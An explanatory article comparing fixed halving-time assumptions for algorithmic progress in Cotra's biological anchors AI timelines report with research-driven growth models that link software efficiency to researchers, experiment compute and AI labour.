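# Fixed halving times and research-driven models of algorithmic progress in AI timelines

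## What is being forecast, and what are the two ways of forecasting it?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of capability. In one influential kind, the forecaster estimates how much computation a developer would need to train a sufficiently capable system, and then when a developer could afford that much. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so the forecaster must also assume how fast algorithms will improve. Forecasters have done this in two ways. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed in her 2020 report that the computation needed would halve at a fixed interval. She announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and most writers call it "biological anchors" because it estimates the computation needed by comparison with brains and evolution. Several later forecasters have instead calculated the pace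 of improvement from the researchers, computers and money that go into AI research.

Cotra forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. She asked in which year an AI project could obtain the computation needed to train a single transformative model, which is a somewhat narrower question than when such AI will arrive, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. Other work in the same tradition uses other milestones. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The two milestones are probably close together, but a date forecast for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

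### Training computation

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out the rules it follows. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A speech-recognition model, for example, receives a recording, guesses the words and then receives the right answer. The training process adjusts the model's internal settings so that it will do a little better on similar recordings. This happens millions of times. Each attempt takes arithmetic, and a larger model needs more arithmetic per attempt. Training also takes more arithmetic when a single attempt at the task takes a long time.

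Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 5,000 times as much. It also estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

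Forecasters who use computation to predict transformative AI measure progress in FLOP partly because computation has a standard unit, while data and algorithms do not. Epoch AI also argues that computation has plausibly been the main bottleneck. Researchers proposed many of the successful methods of modern AI decades ago, but those methods became competitive only once there was enough computation to run them at scale. Karnofsky points out that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, which could turn out to be prohibitively difficult. A compute-based forecast therefore covers only when enough computation will be available, and the forecaster must separately judge how long the other requirements will take.

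This approach predates the current generation of AI. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all based predictions on the number of operations per second that the human brain performs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train something like a brain, and explicitly estimated how much that amount would fall as algorithms improved.

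### Software efficiency and halving times

A better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a graph of capability against training computation. A useful innovation, such as a better way of representing word order or a better filter for the training data, shifts the whole curve to the left, so every level of capability requires less computation by some factor. A developer who uses as much computation as before can then reach a capability that would have required more under the old method.

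Software efficiency, written S, is the accumulated size of that factor since a base year. If S = 10, a given capability takes a tenth of the computation it took in the base year. "Algorithms" is a loose label for the cause, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by S. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at S = 10 has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, because matching it with base-year methods would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP.

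In a fixed-trend model, S doubles at a constant interval, so the requirement halves at the same interval:

requirement(t) = requirement(2020) × 2^(−t/h)

If t is the number of years since 2020 and h is the halving time in years, software efficiency is S(t) = 2^(t/h), which grows by a factor of 2^(1/h) each year. Some authors report halving times and others report yearly factors. Small differences in either lead to very large differences in projected efficiency over a decade.

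| Halving time | Yearly growth of S | S after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.26× | 10 |
| 2.5 years | 1.32× | 16 |
| 14 months | 1.81× | 380 |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 33,000 |
| 5 months | 5.28× | 17 million |

The lower three rows come from a single measurement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the computation needed for a set level of performance fell. Their central estimate was a halving about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Ten years of progress would reduce the computation needed by a factor of a few hundred at the slow end of that interval and many millions at the fast end. Few other measured quantities in a timelines forecast are this uncertain.

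Similar halving times can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates by converting them to halving times, which come out at 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of the estimates concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished one, which can fall for different reasons.

S may also not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain from better methods depends on the scale at which it is measured. For small models, comparable to a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of only about 8 times over the LSTM, an older design. At the scale of 2023 the gain was much larger, and 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Most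 of the rest came from a change in how developers divide computation between model size and training data. On this account, a smooth halving curve averages over long periods of slow progress and a few jumps. This complicates both a fixed trend and any input-driven model that summarises software progress in a single S.

### How a falling requirement meets a rising budget

In his account of Cotra's model, Davidson divides a compute-based forecast into three parts: the computation that the milestone would take with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest affordable training run, which depends on how much developers will spend and how much computation a dollar buys. The forecast date is when the largest affordable run first meets the requirement. Nobody knows precisely how much computation the milestone would take with 2020 algorithms,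 so Cotra gave that quantity a probability distribution, and her model produces a probability for each year rather than a single date.

It is often easier to do the sum in effective compute. The requirement then stays at its 2020 level, and the budget rises both because training runs grow and because S grows. If effective compute increases by the same factor every year:

years until crossing = log₁₀(gap) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth of effective compute)

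Suppose that the largest run in 2020 used 10²³ FLOP and that the milestone would take 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in about 21.6 years. At 10.7 times a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude annually and takes about 11.7 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters assumed the lower rate, and Epoch AI later measured the higher one.

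These figures are illustrative, since the 12 orders of magnitude are a round number and growth is unlikely to stay constant for two decades. By coincidence, 3.6 appears a second time in the review, as the measured yearly growth of physical computation alone. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithms, that growth makes up the 10.7.

The same formula shows how much algorithmic progress affects the forecast date. Suppose physical computation grows fivefold a year and the starting gap is still 12 orders of magnitude. With a halving time h of 2.5 years, effective compute grows 6.6-fold a year and the crossing comes after 14.6 years. With h at 8 months and nothing else changed, it grows 14.1-fold a year and the crossing comes after 10.4 years, about four years sooner.

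### What happens if half the researchers leave?

The two kinds of model differ in what makes S grow. The difference shows in how each model's forecast would respond if half of all AI researchers left the field tomorrow and nobody replaced them.

In a fixed-trend model, the forecast doesn't change, because the formula for the requirement contains elapsed time and a halving time h, and neither depends on how many people do research. Economists would call such a trend exogenous, meaning that its value comes from outside the model. A forecaster who heard the news could lengthen h by hand, but the model gives no basis for choosing between a 10% increase and a doubling. Putting a probability distribution on h or imposing a ceiling at which progress stops can represent uncertainty better, but the trend still doesn't respond to changes in research.

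Forecasters who use a fixed trend assume that whatever produced the past rate of improvement, including growth in the number of researchers, will continue in much the same way. They can still think that researchers matter. The assumption would fail if, for example, half the researchers left the field.

In an input-driven (or endogenous) model, the growth of S depends on research input, which combines research labour with experiment compute (the computation researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the final training run). Halving the labour therefore makes S rise more slowly, so the requirement falls more slowly and the crossing comes later. Davidson notes that doubling the amount of research talent would less than double the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's efforts and some work is hard to do in parallel. By the same reasoning, halving it would probably slow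 progress by less than half. How much less, and how far the remaining researchers could compensate by running more experiments, are empirical questions.

So far the inputs have all come from human decisions, as companies hire staff, buy chips and set budgets. A further version of the model lets AI systems supply some of the research labour, which creates a feedback loop. Better algorithms raise effective compute, the resulting AI systems can take over more research tasks, and their work improves the algorithms again.

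With AI labour included, the answer to the thought experiment depends on when the researchers leave. If they leave while AI systems can do little of their work, the loss slows progress directly and also delays when AI could replace them. If they leave later, AI systems may do much of their work, but any task that AI still cannot perform could hold up the rest.

Algorithmic progress can therefore be modelled in three ways: as a fixed trend, as driven by inputs that humans supply, or as driven by inputs that include AI labour. The last two are easy to confuse, partly because the label "endogenous" covers both and partly because Davidson's model, the best-known successor to Cotra's, introduced them together. Davidson replaced Cotra's steady growth in algorithms and hardware with growth that responds to research spending, and forecast that this spending would accelerate as AGI drew near. As a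 separate change, he allowed AI systems to automate part of the research before AGI arrives.

The two changes can affect a forecast differently. AI labour adds to whatever humans supply, and Davidson reports that including it shortens timelines. Human-supplied inputs can move the forecast date either way relative to a fixed trend. The date comes sooner if research spending accelerates and later if half the researchers leave.

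## Why did the 2020 biological anchors report use a fixed halving time?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made six estimates of the computation a transformative model would take with 2020 algorithms. She gave each estimate its own halving time, between 2 and 3.5 years, and none of these halving times depends on how much research anyone does.

Epoch AI's guide explains what each of the six estimates, the "biological anchors", takes from biology. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra counted the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, and for the evolution anchor, the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. The three neural network anchors assume a model that runs on about ten times as much computation as a human brain, and Cotra extrapolated from existing AI models how much training it would need. These three differ in their effective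 horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The genome anchor assumes a model that takes a similar amount of computation to run but has far fewer adjustable parameters, only as many as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest total gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
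| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, long horizon (days to decades) | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× |

Cotra capped the total gain for each anchor, as the last column shows, and assumed that technically harder problems leave more room for improvement. The halving times also tend to be shorter for anchors with larger requirements. Anchors with a two-year halving time carry more than half of the weight in her forecast.

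### How the halving times affect the date

Each anchor has its own probability distribution for the requirement, and better algorithms move the whole distribution down a little each year. With a two-year halving time, for example, software efficiency reaches 32 by 2030, and the median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 10³³ FLOP. The probability that a developer can afford a transformative model in a given year is then the share of the distribution that lies below the largest affordable training run. Writing A(t) for that run, F for an anchor's 2020 requirement, S(t) for its software efficiency and w for its weight, the forecast is:

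P(affordable by year t) = sum over anchors of w × P(F < A(t) × S(t))

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra projected A(t) by assuming that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cheaper computation adds 0.4 doublings a year, and higher spending adds 0.5. Algorithms with a two-year halving time add another 0.5, a little over a third of the total of 1.4. With a halving time of 3.5 years, they account for about a quarter. These shares hold only until the various limits take effect, but they show that algorithms were a substantial part of the forecast, though not the largest.

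The complete model gave a 10% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Cotra rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### From AlexNet to a two-year halving time

Cotra distinguished steady, incremental improvements in designs and training methods from algorithmic breakthroughs that make an impossible training problem feasible. The halving times represent the incremental improvements, for which she had a measurement.

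Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). According to the passage of her report quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it classified images from ImageNet, a standard test collection, as well as AlexNet had in 2012, and recorded how much computation the training took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less than AlexNet. That is about five and a half halvings over seven years, or one every 15 months or so. The curve that Hernandez and Brown fitted to all six models gave a halving time of 16 months.

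Hernandez and Brown also cited a longer series from outside machine learning. It measured how long commercial software took, on fixed hardware, to solve a standard set of mixed integer programs (optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers). That time halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was the only other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress that Cotra knew of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it, and MIRI's post *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* lists the domains: testing whether logical formulas can be satisfied, playing chess and Go, simulating physics, factoring numbers, mixed integer programming and parts of machine learning. Grace found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much improvement as hardware, although the data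 were often noisy.

Cotra did not examine Grace's results in detail because most of them predate the deep learning boom and concern other kinds of software, and because they are hard to convert into a fall in the computation needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who knew the work and thought it consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months. A rough check supports the slower part of that range. If hardware performance doubled every 18 months and algorithms contributed between half as much as hardware and the same amount, the halving time would be 18 to 36 months.

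Both sources therefore suggested progress at least as fast as the rates Cotra eventually used. She assumed slower progress for two reasons.

Cotra's main concern was that the measurements came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could directly reduce the compute needed to train one. Any reduction would have to come from work on other systems, such as image classifiers or language models, and Cotra thought that some of the gain might not carry over. This is a reasonable worry about using a single benchmark, but the benchmark could equally have understated progress elsewhere. Hernandez and Brown found faster improvement for some language and game-playing systems than for image recognition.

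Cotra also suggested that a transformative task might contain several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Suppose three such problems each account for a third of the training compute. If researchers halve the compute needed for one and make no progress on the others, the total falls by only a sixth. This argument is much weaker if one general method reduces the compute needed for all of them, as a better design for a single large model might.

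Neither argument gives a size for the adjustment. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the figure the other way. Her halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the 16 months measured for AlexNet, and the longest, at 42 months, lies outside Christiano's range altogether. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time would raise software efficiency about 180-fold, while a two-year halving time raises it 32-fold and a 3.5-year one only about sevenfold. The adjustment thus removed most of the projected gain. (The later 8-month estimate for language models by Ho and colleagues pointed the other way, although the proceedings version of their paper gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months.)

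Her main argument for slower progress is about research input, since she expected less progress on problems that researchers were not working on directly. By the same logic, progress should speed up once transformative AI is close enough for many well-funded researchers to work on it directly. A longer fixed halving time can account for the slower progress, but not for the later speed-up.

### What Cotra said about the choice, and what is inference

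Cotra wrote that she had spent less time thinking about algorithmic progress than about any of the model's other three main components. When she released the report, she explained in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the framework's high-level structure and had not pinned down many of the inputs well. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also notes that she spent most of her time on the distribution for the 2020 requirement.

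Lack of time explains why the number is rough, but not fully why the report assumes a fixed trend, since a forecaster can also put rough numbers into a model driven by research inputs. Where Cotra derives her halving times, she defends a rate of progress and does not compare a fixed trend with a model of research. Any account of why she chose a fixed trend is therefore partly inference.

One likely reason is a shortage of data. Estimating how progress responds to research requires a record of software efficiency and a matching record of the researchers and experiment compute behind it, while estimating a fixed trend requires only the efficiency record. Cotra had six data points on efficiency from one image-recognition benchmark, and a review of mostly older software. As she describes them, neither source included a measure of research input. The evidence also made a trend seem natural, because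 Grace found that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years.

Still, Cotra assigned probabilities to other quantities despite missing data, including the effective horizon of a transformative task, which nobody had measured, and how well 2020 designs compare with the brain. She could have done the same for the returns to research. Three years later, Davidson replaced her trend with growth that responds to research spending. The smoothness of past progress is also weak support for a fixed trend, since a steadily growing research effort could produce a smooth curve too.

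Cotra's forecast gave some reason to expect research input to change. She estimated that the most expensive published training run had cost about $1 million, and she expected runs of about $1 billion by 2025. She also estimated that a whole project, including experiments and staff, cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. Even if it fell from 100 to 2, the cost of a project would rise from $100 million to $2 billion. Not all of the extra money would go to improving algorithms, but a twentyfold increase makes it less obvious that progress would continue at the same pace. It might if improvements became harder to find at a matching rate, but Cotra's halving times do not show whether she expected that.

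Cotra's halving times also contain no term for AI systems' contribution to AI research, although she foresaw one. In the part of the report about short-horizon models, she described code-completion tools that already seemed a little useful for routine programming in 2020. She expected that similar models could help research assistants write routine code, find errors, and look up and summarise papers. A reader who expected this contribution to be large had to shorten the halving time by hand.

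### Did uncertainty about the requirement make the rest unimportant?

Cotra may also have chosen a simple treatment because a different uncertainty was much larger. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said her estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, it might have made sense to spend most of her effort on that estimate.

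Much of the range comes from the effective horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. Her formula for the neural network anchors shows why:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds, and P is the number of adjustable parameters. A model of that size needs K × P^α pieces of feedback, with K and α estimated from existing models. Training computation is proportional to H. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and the full range in her model covers nine orders of magnitude.

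The two uncertainties can be compared in years. At 1.4 doublings of effective compute a year, nine orders of magnitude take about 21 years and 22 orders of magnitude take about 52 years. If the requirement is known and the remaining gap is 25 doublings, or a factor of about 34 million, Christiano's fastest halving time, 13 months, closes the gap in about 14 years, and his slowest, 36 months, in about 20. These calculations leave out the limits on prices, spending and algorithms. Within the range of halving times that Cotra had reason to consider, uncertainty about the halving time mattered several times less than uncertainty about the requirement.

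That justifies Cotra's priorities better than it justifies the result. A wide distribution over the requirement spreads the forecast in both directions, and errors in different anchors can offset one another. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so a forecast based on one central anchor comes out almost the same. But Cotra slowed algorithmic progress for every anchor, so if that adjustment was a mistake, it made every anchor's date too late. The adjustment could therefore bias the median forecast even if it contributed little to the spread.

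The comparison also covers only constant rates. If rising research spending or AI assistance shortened the halving time year after year, the effect could be far larger than the six-year difference between Christiano's two extremes. A forecaster can't infer from uncertainty about the requirement whether the halving time will shorten in this way.

### A number that readers could change

Cotra also seems to have wanted a model that other people could adjust. She published a template spreadsheet alongside her own best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. *Draft report on AI timelines* adds that the research organisation Ought had connected the model to its forecasting platform, so that readers could see other people's estimates for various inputs. A halving time suits this use because readers can understand it immediately and change it in a single cell. To adjust an input-driven model,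 they would have had to estimate how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.

Readers did use the model in this way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled changing each parameter in the spreadsheet to the value he thought right, which gave him a median of around 2030. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he argued that the framework has very few built-in assumptions. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck, for instance, can raise the 2020 requirement and enter whatever rate of improvement in data gathering seems likely. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with the answers superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) gave in a tournament.

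This flexibility is also a weakness, because the spreadsheet can produce almost any date. A critic of Kokotajlo's exercise objected that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050 just as easily, the forecaster probably started with an intuition and then chose parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

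Kokotajlo's defence also works less well for algorithmic progress than for data. Readers can easily enter a faster trend, but the spreadsheet doesn't model how research affects progress. A reader who believes that progress depends on spending therefore has to calculate the trend elsewhere and recalculate it whenever the spending forecast changes.

### Hobbhahn's objection and Karnofsky's defence

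Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to change as few of Cotra's parameters as possible in his 2022 post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, but he thought her model was probably overconfident. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he explained that it uses fixed single values for core variables, including algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of computation prices, where he would have preferred probability distributions that change over time.

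His objection combines two problems. The first is that a single value leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate. In the example with a gap of 25 doublings, a two-year halving time puts the crossing about 18 years away, while Christiano's range puts it anywhere from 14 to 20 years away. Drawing the halving time from a distribution would solve this, and would widen the forecast most noticeably for people who feel fairly sure of the requirement. The second problem is that the value never changes in response to events, and a distribution over constant halving times would not solve that.

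To account for uncertainty about her inputs, Cotra used her conservative and aggressive forecasts to test how far the median could reasonably move, and concluded that plausible medians ran from 2040 to 2080. But her best-guess probabilities do not show that range, because they come from one set of halving times. Hobbhahn's criticism seems right on this point.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that it had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but still found it useful for setting bounds on the possible dates.

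The choice fits what Open Philanthropy wanted to know. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for its decisions was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, that would justify putting more money into AI risk and making more specific bets about which institutions and designs would matter. If there had been no plausible case for the next 30 years, the foundation would have leaned towards slower projects, such as work with high-school students. The decision didn't require an exact median. Assuming slow algorithmic progress is also safe when trying to show that an early date is possible, because a case that holds with a halving time of two or three years is stronger with a shorter one.

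A fixed halving time is better suited to setting a late bound on the arrival of transformative AI than an early one. Epoch AI suggests that training one very large model is such a brute-force route to transformative AI that the date of that training run can serve as a soft upper limit on the arrival date. A slow halving time makes this limit more cautious, as long as research continues at roughly its past scale and the required improvements remain possible. If funding collapsed, algorithms could improve more slowly than Cotra assumed, and the limit would no longer hold. A slow halving time is a poor guide to the earliest plausible date because it leaves out both faster progress from larger research budgets and any contribution from AI systems to the research.

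## How does a model make software progress depend on researchers, compute and money?

Forecasters who wanted algorithmic progress to respond to research, as it could not in Cotra's spreadsheet, borrowed an equation from growth economics, the study of what makes economies grow. For software efficiency, it is:

dS/dt = θ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the current efficiency of software, and the left-hand side is how fast S is rising at a given moment. On the right, R is the amount of research under way, and θ, λ and β are constants. In the simplest version, people do all the research.

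### What each term means

Research input (R) includes labour and experiment compute. For example, a researcher might spend a month designing a better filter for training data, then train several small models to see whether it helps.

The exponent λ determines how much faster S rises when research input R goes up. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the pace. The exponent is lower if people duplicate one another's work, as when two companies discover the same cheaper training method in the same month. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). If λ is 0.5, doubling R raises the pace by 41%, and halving R lowers it by 29%.

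The last term, S^(1−β), represents the effect of past progress on new progress. The economist Charles Jones describes two opposite possibilities in *Growth and Ideas* (2004). Past discoveries may make researchers more productive, which he calls "standing on shoulders". The Transformer, for instance, gave researchers a design that they could keep improving. Alternatively, past discoveries may make new ones harder to find, as each catch does in a pond with a limited stock of fish. For example, researchers can save computation by removing duplicate documents from the training data, but only once.

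β captures the net result. If β is 0, a given amount of research raises S by the same percentage however advanced software already is. If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more research. Both of Jones's effects can be present at once. With β between 0 and 1, past progress helps researchers add to S in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep the percentage gains coming at the same rate.

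θ only sets the scale. If S and R both equal 1 in the base year, θ is the growth rate of S in that year.

### From growing research to a steady halving time

A halving time depends on the percentage growth of S, so the next step is to divide both sides by S:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

More research raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. The growth rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel, which requires R^λ and S^β to grow equally fast. If R grows at rate g, R^λ grows at λ × g, while S^β grows at β times the growth rate of S. Setting these equal gives the steady state:

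growth rate of S = (λ ÷ β) × g = r × g

The ratio r is the returns to software research, or the number of doublings of S that each doubling of research input eventually yields. Suppose r = 1 and research input grows 50% a year. S then also grows 50% a year, and the computation needed for a given capability halves every 1.7 years. With r = 2, S would grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 a year and the halving time would be about 10 months. With r = 0.5 it would be 3.4 years. (The formula uses continuously compounded rates, so r becomes an exponent on the yearly factor.)

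S moves towards this steady state from either side. If it is growing faster than r × g, difficulty rises faster than research can make up for, and growth slows. If it is growing more slowly, research gains on difficulty and growth picks up. Jones works out how long this takes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). Writing g₀ for the initial growth rate of S and g* for the steady one, the time to get halfway is:

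half-life = ln((g₀ + g*) ÷ g₀) ÷ (β × g*)

Suppose research input has been growing about 22% a year, and its growth then rises to 50%. With r = 1, the growth of S eventually rises from 22% to 50% too. Half of that rise takes 2.7 years if λ and β are both 1, but more than 13 years if they are both 0.2, even though r is the same. A forecaster can therefore use r to work out the eventual growth rate, but needs the individual values of λ and β to work out how soon S will approach it.

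S can keep growing at a constant rate only if research input keeps growing. If λ and β are both 1 and research input stays at its base-year level, the first doubling of S takes 2.5 years and the second almost 5. If research input instead doubles once and then grows 50% a year as before, S ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate of S eventually returns to 50%. Economists call this a level effect, and such effects can be large. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model, and most of the rest to level effects such as more schooling and a larger share of people in research.

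The equation also allows S to grow forever, which is unlikely if every method needs some minimum amount of computation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls to zero as S approaches a maximum. If the maximum is 10,000, the growth rate at S = 100 is half what the basic equation would give, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale.

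Real progress is less smooth than either version. The chess program Stockfish became steadily more efficient between 2013 and 2024, with small fluctuations, but made a large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore add random fluctuations and jumps to the equation, which otherwise describes only the average path.

### Chips, crops and the origin of the equation

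In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers would make the economy grow twice as fast indefinitely. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that data from industrialised economies contradict this prediction. He modified Romer's model so that growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

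That result applies to AI forecasts too. An input-driven model calculates the growth of S, but the forecaster still has to forecast the growth of R or explain it with further equations. Erdil and colleagues point out that the fixed trend is a special case of the same equation. If λ and β are both 0, R and S drop out of the growth-rate formula, leaving only θ. Cotra's two-year halving time corresponds to a θ of 0.35.

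The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They compared research effort with the resulting progress in several industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as Moore's law describes, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

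Jones uses this case to show how to estimate β. Chip density grew at a stable 35% a year, which would look like a fixed trend to anyone who looked only at density, but research increased 18-fold over the same period. If β had been 0, density should have ended up growing 18 times as fast. Jones puts β at about 0.2, which gives an r of about 5 if λ is 1. Even a β this low implies a large fall in research productivity, because density doubled about 20 times in four decades. With β at 0.2, 20 doublings make the next doubling 2⁴ = 16 times as hard as the first, which is close to the observed increase in research.

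For the US economy as a whole, Jones gives a β of about 3, again assuming that λ is 1. That makes r about a third, or one-fifteenth of the value for chips. Because r varies so widely, a forecaster can take the equation from economics but has to estimate r from data on AI software.

Some critics dispute whether these results show that ideas are getting harder to find. The OECD gives the example of US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year. On one view, ideas were not getting harder to find, because the same effort kept producing the same absolute gain. This is the case where β = 1 in the equation. Bloom and colleagues would count it as falling productivity, because 1.5 bushels is a shrinking percentage of a growing yield. The percentage is the better measure for AI timelines, which depend on how often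 the computation requirement halves. If S rose by a constant absolute amount, each halving would take twice as long as the one before.

### Combining researchers with experiment compute

The research in these economic studies is mostly measured in people or money. For software, a count of researchers can miss an important input, because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, growth in the computation available for experiments may also contribute to progress. AI forecasters therefore often split R into labour (L) and experiment compute (C). The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas form:

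R = L^a × C^(1−a)

The share a lies between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in labour raises R by about a%, and a 1% increase in experiment compute raises it by about (1 − a)%. Suppose a = 0.5, the number of researchers grows 25% a year and experiment compute grows 80% a year. Research input then grows by a factor of √(1.25 × 1.8) = 1.5 a year, the same 50% growth as in the earlier example. If the number of researchers stayed constant and experiment compute kept growing at 80%, research input would grow 34% a year and the halving time would lengthen from 1.7 to 2.4 years.

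*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses this form but defines r as λ × a ÷ β, the number of times S doubles when labour alone doubles. With a = 0.5, an r of 1 as defined above would be 0.5 in that paper's notation.

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If L grows without limit while C stays fixed, R also grows without limit, though more slowly than L. This may be unrealistic, because even a very large staff would have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones if it could run only a few experiments. The constant-elasticity form allows for such a bottleneck:

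R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits R. In that case, as L grows without limit, the labour term disappears and R approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × C. Raising R beyond that ceiling requires more compute.

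The height of the ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The table shows R for a = 0.5 as labour increases and experiment compute stays at its starting level of 1.

| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100× | 10 | 6.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000× | 32 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Without limit | No limit | About 100 | 2 |

The middle value is the AI Futures Model's median estimate, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of the AI Futures Model's developers rejected Cobb-Douglas because it would imply that infinite compute produces infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers. METR nevertheless uses Cobb-Douglas in its own simpler model, partly because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters.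 The table supports this choice for a ρ of −0.15, since the two forms differ by about a tenth when labour rises tenfold and by about a third when it rises a hundredfold. If ρ were −1, however, they would differ greatly even for a tenfold increase.

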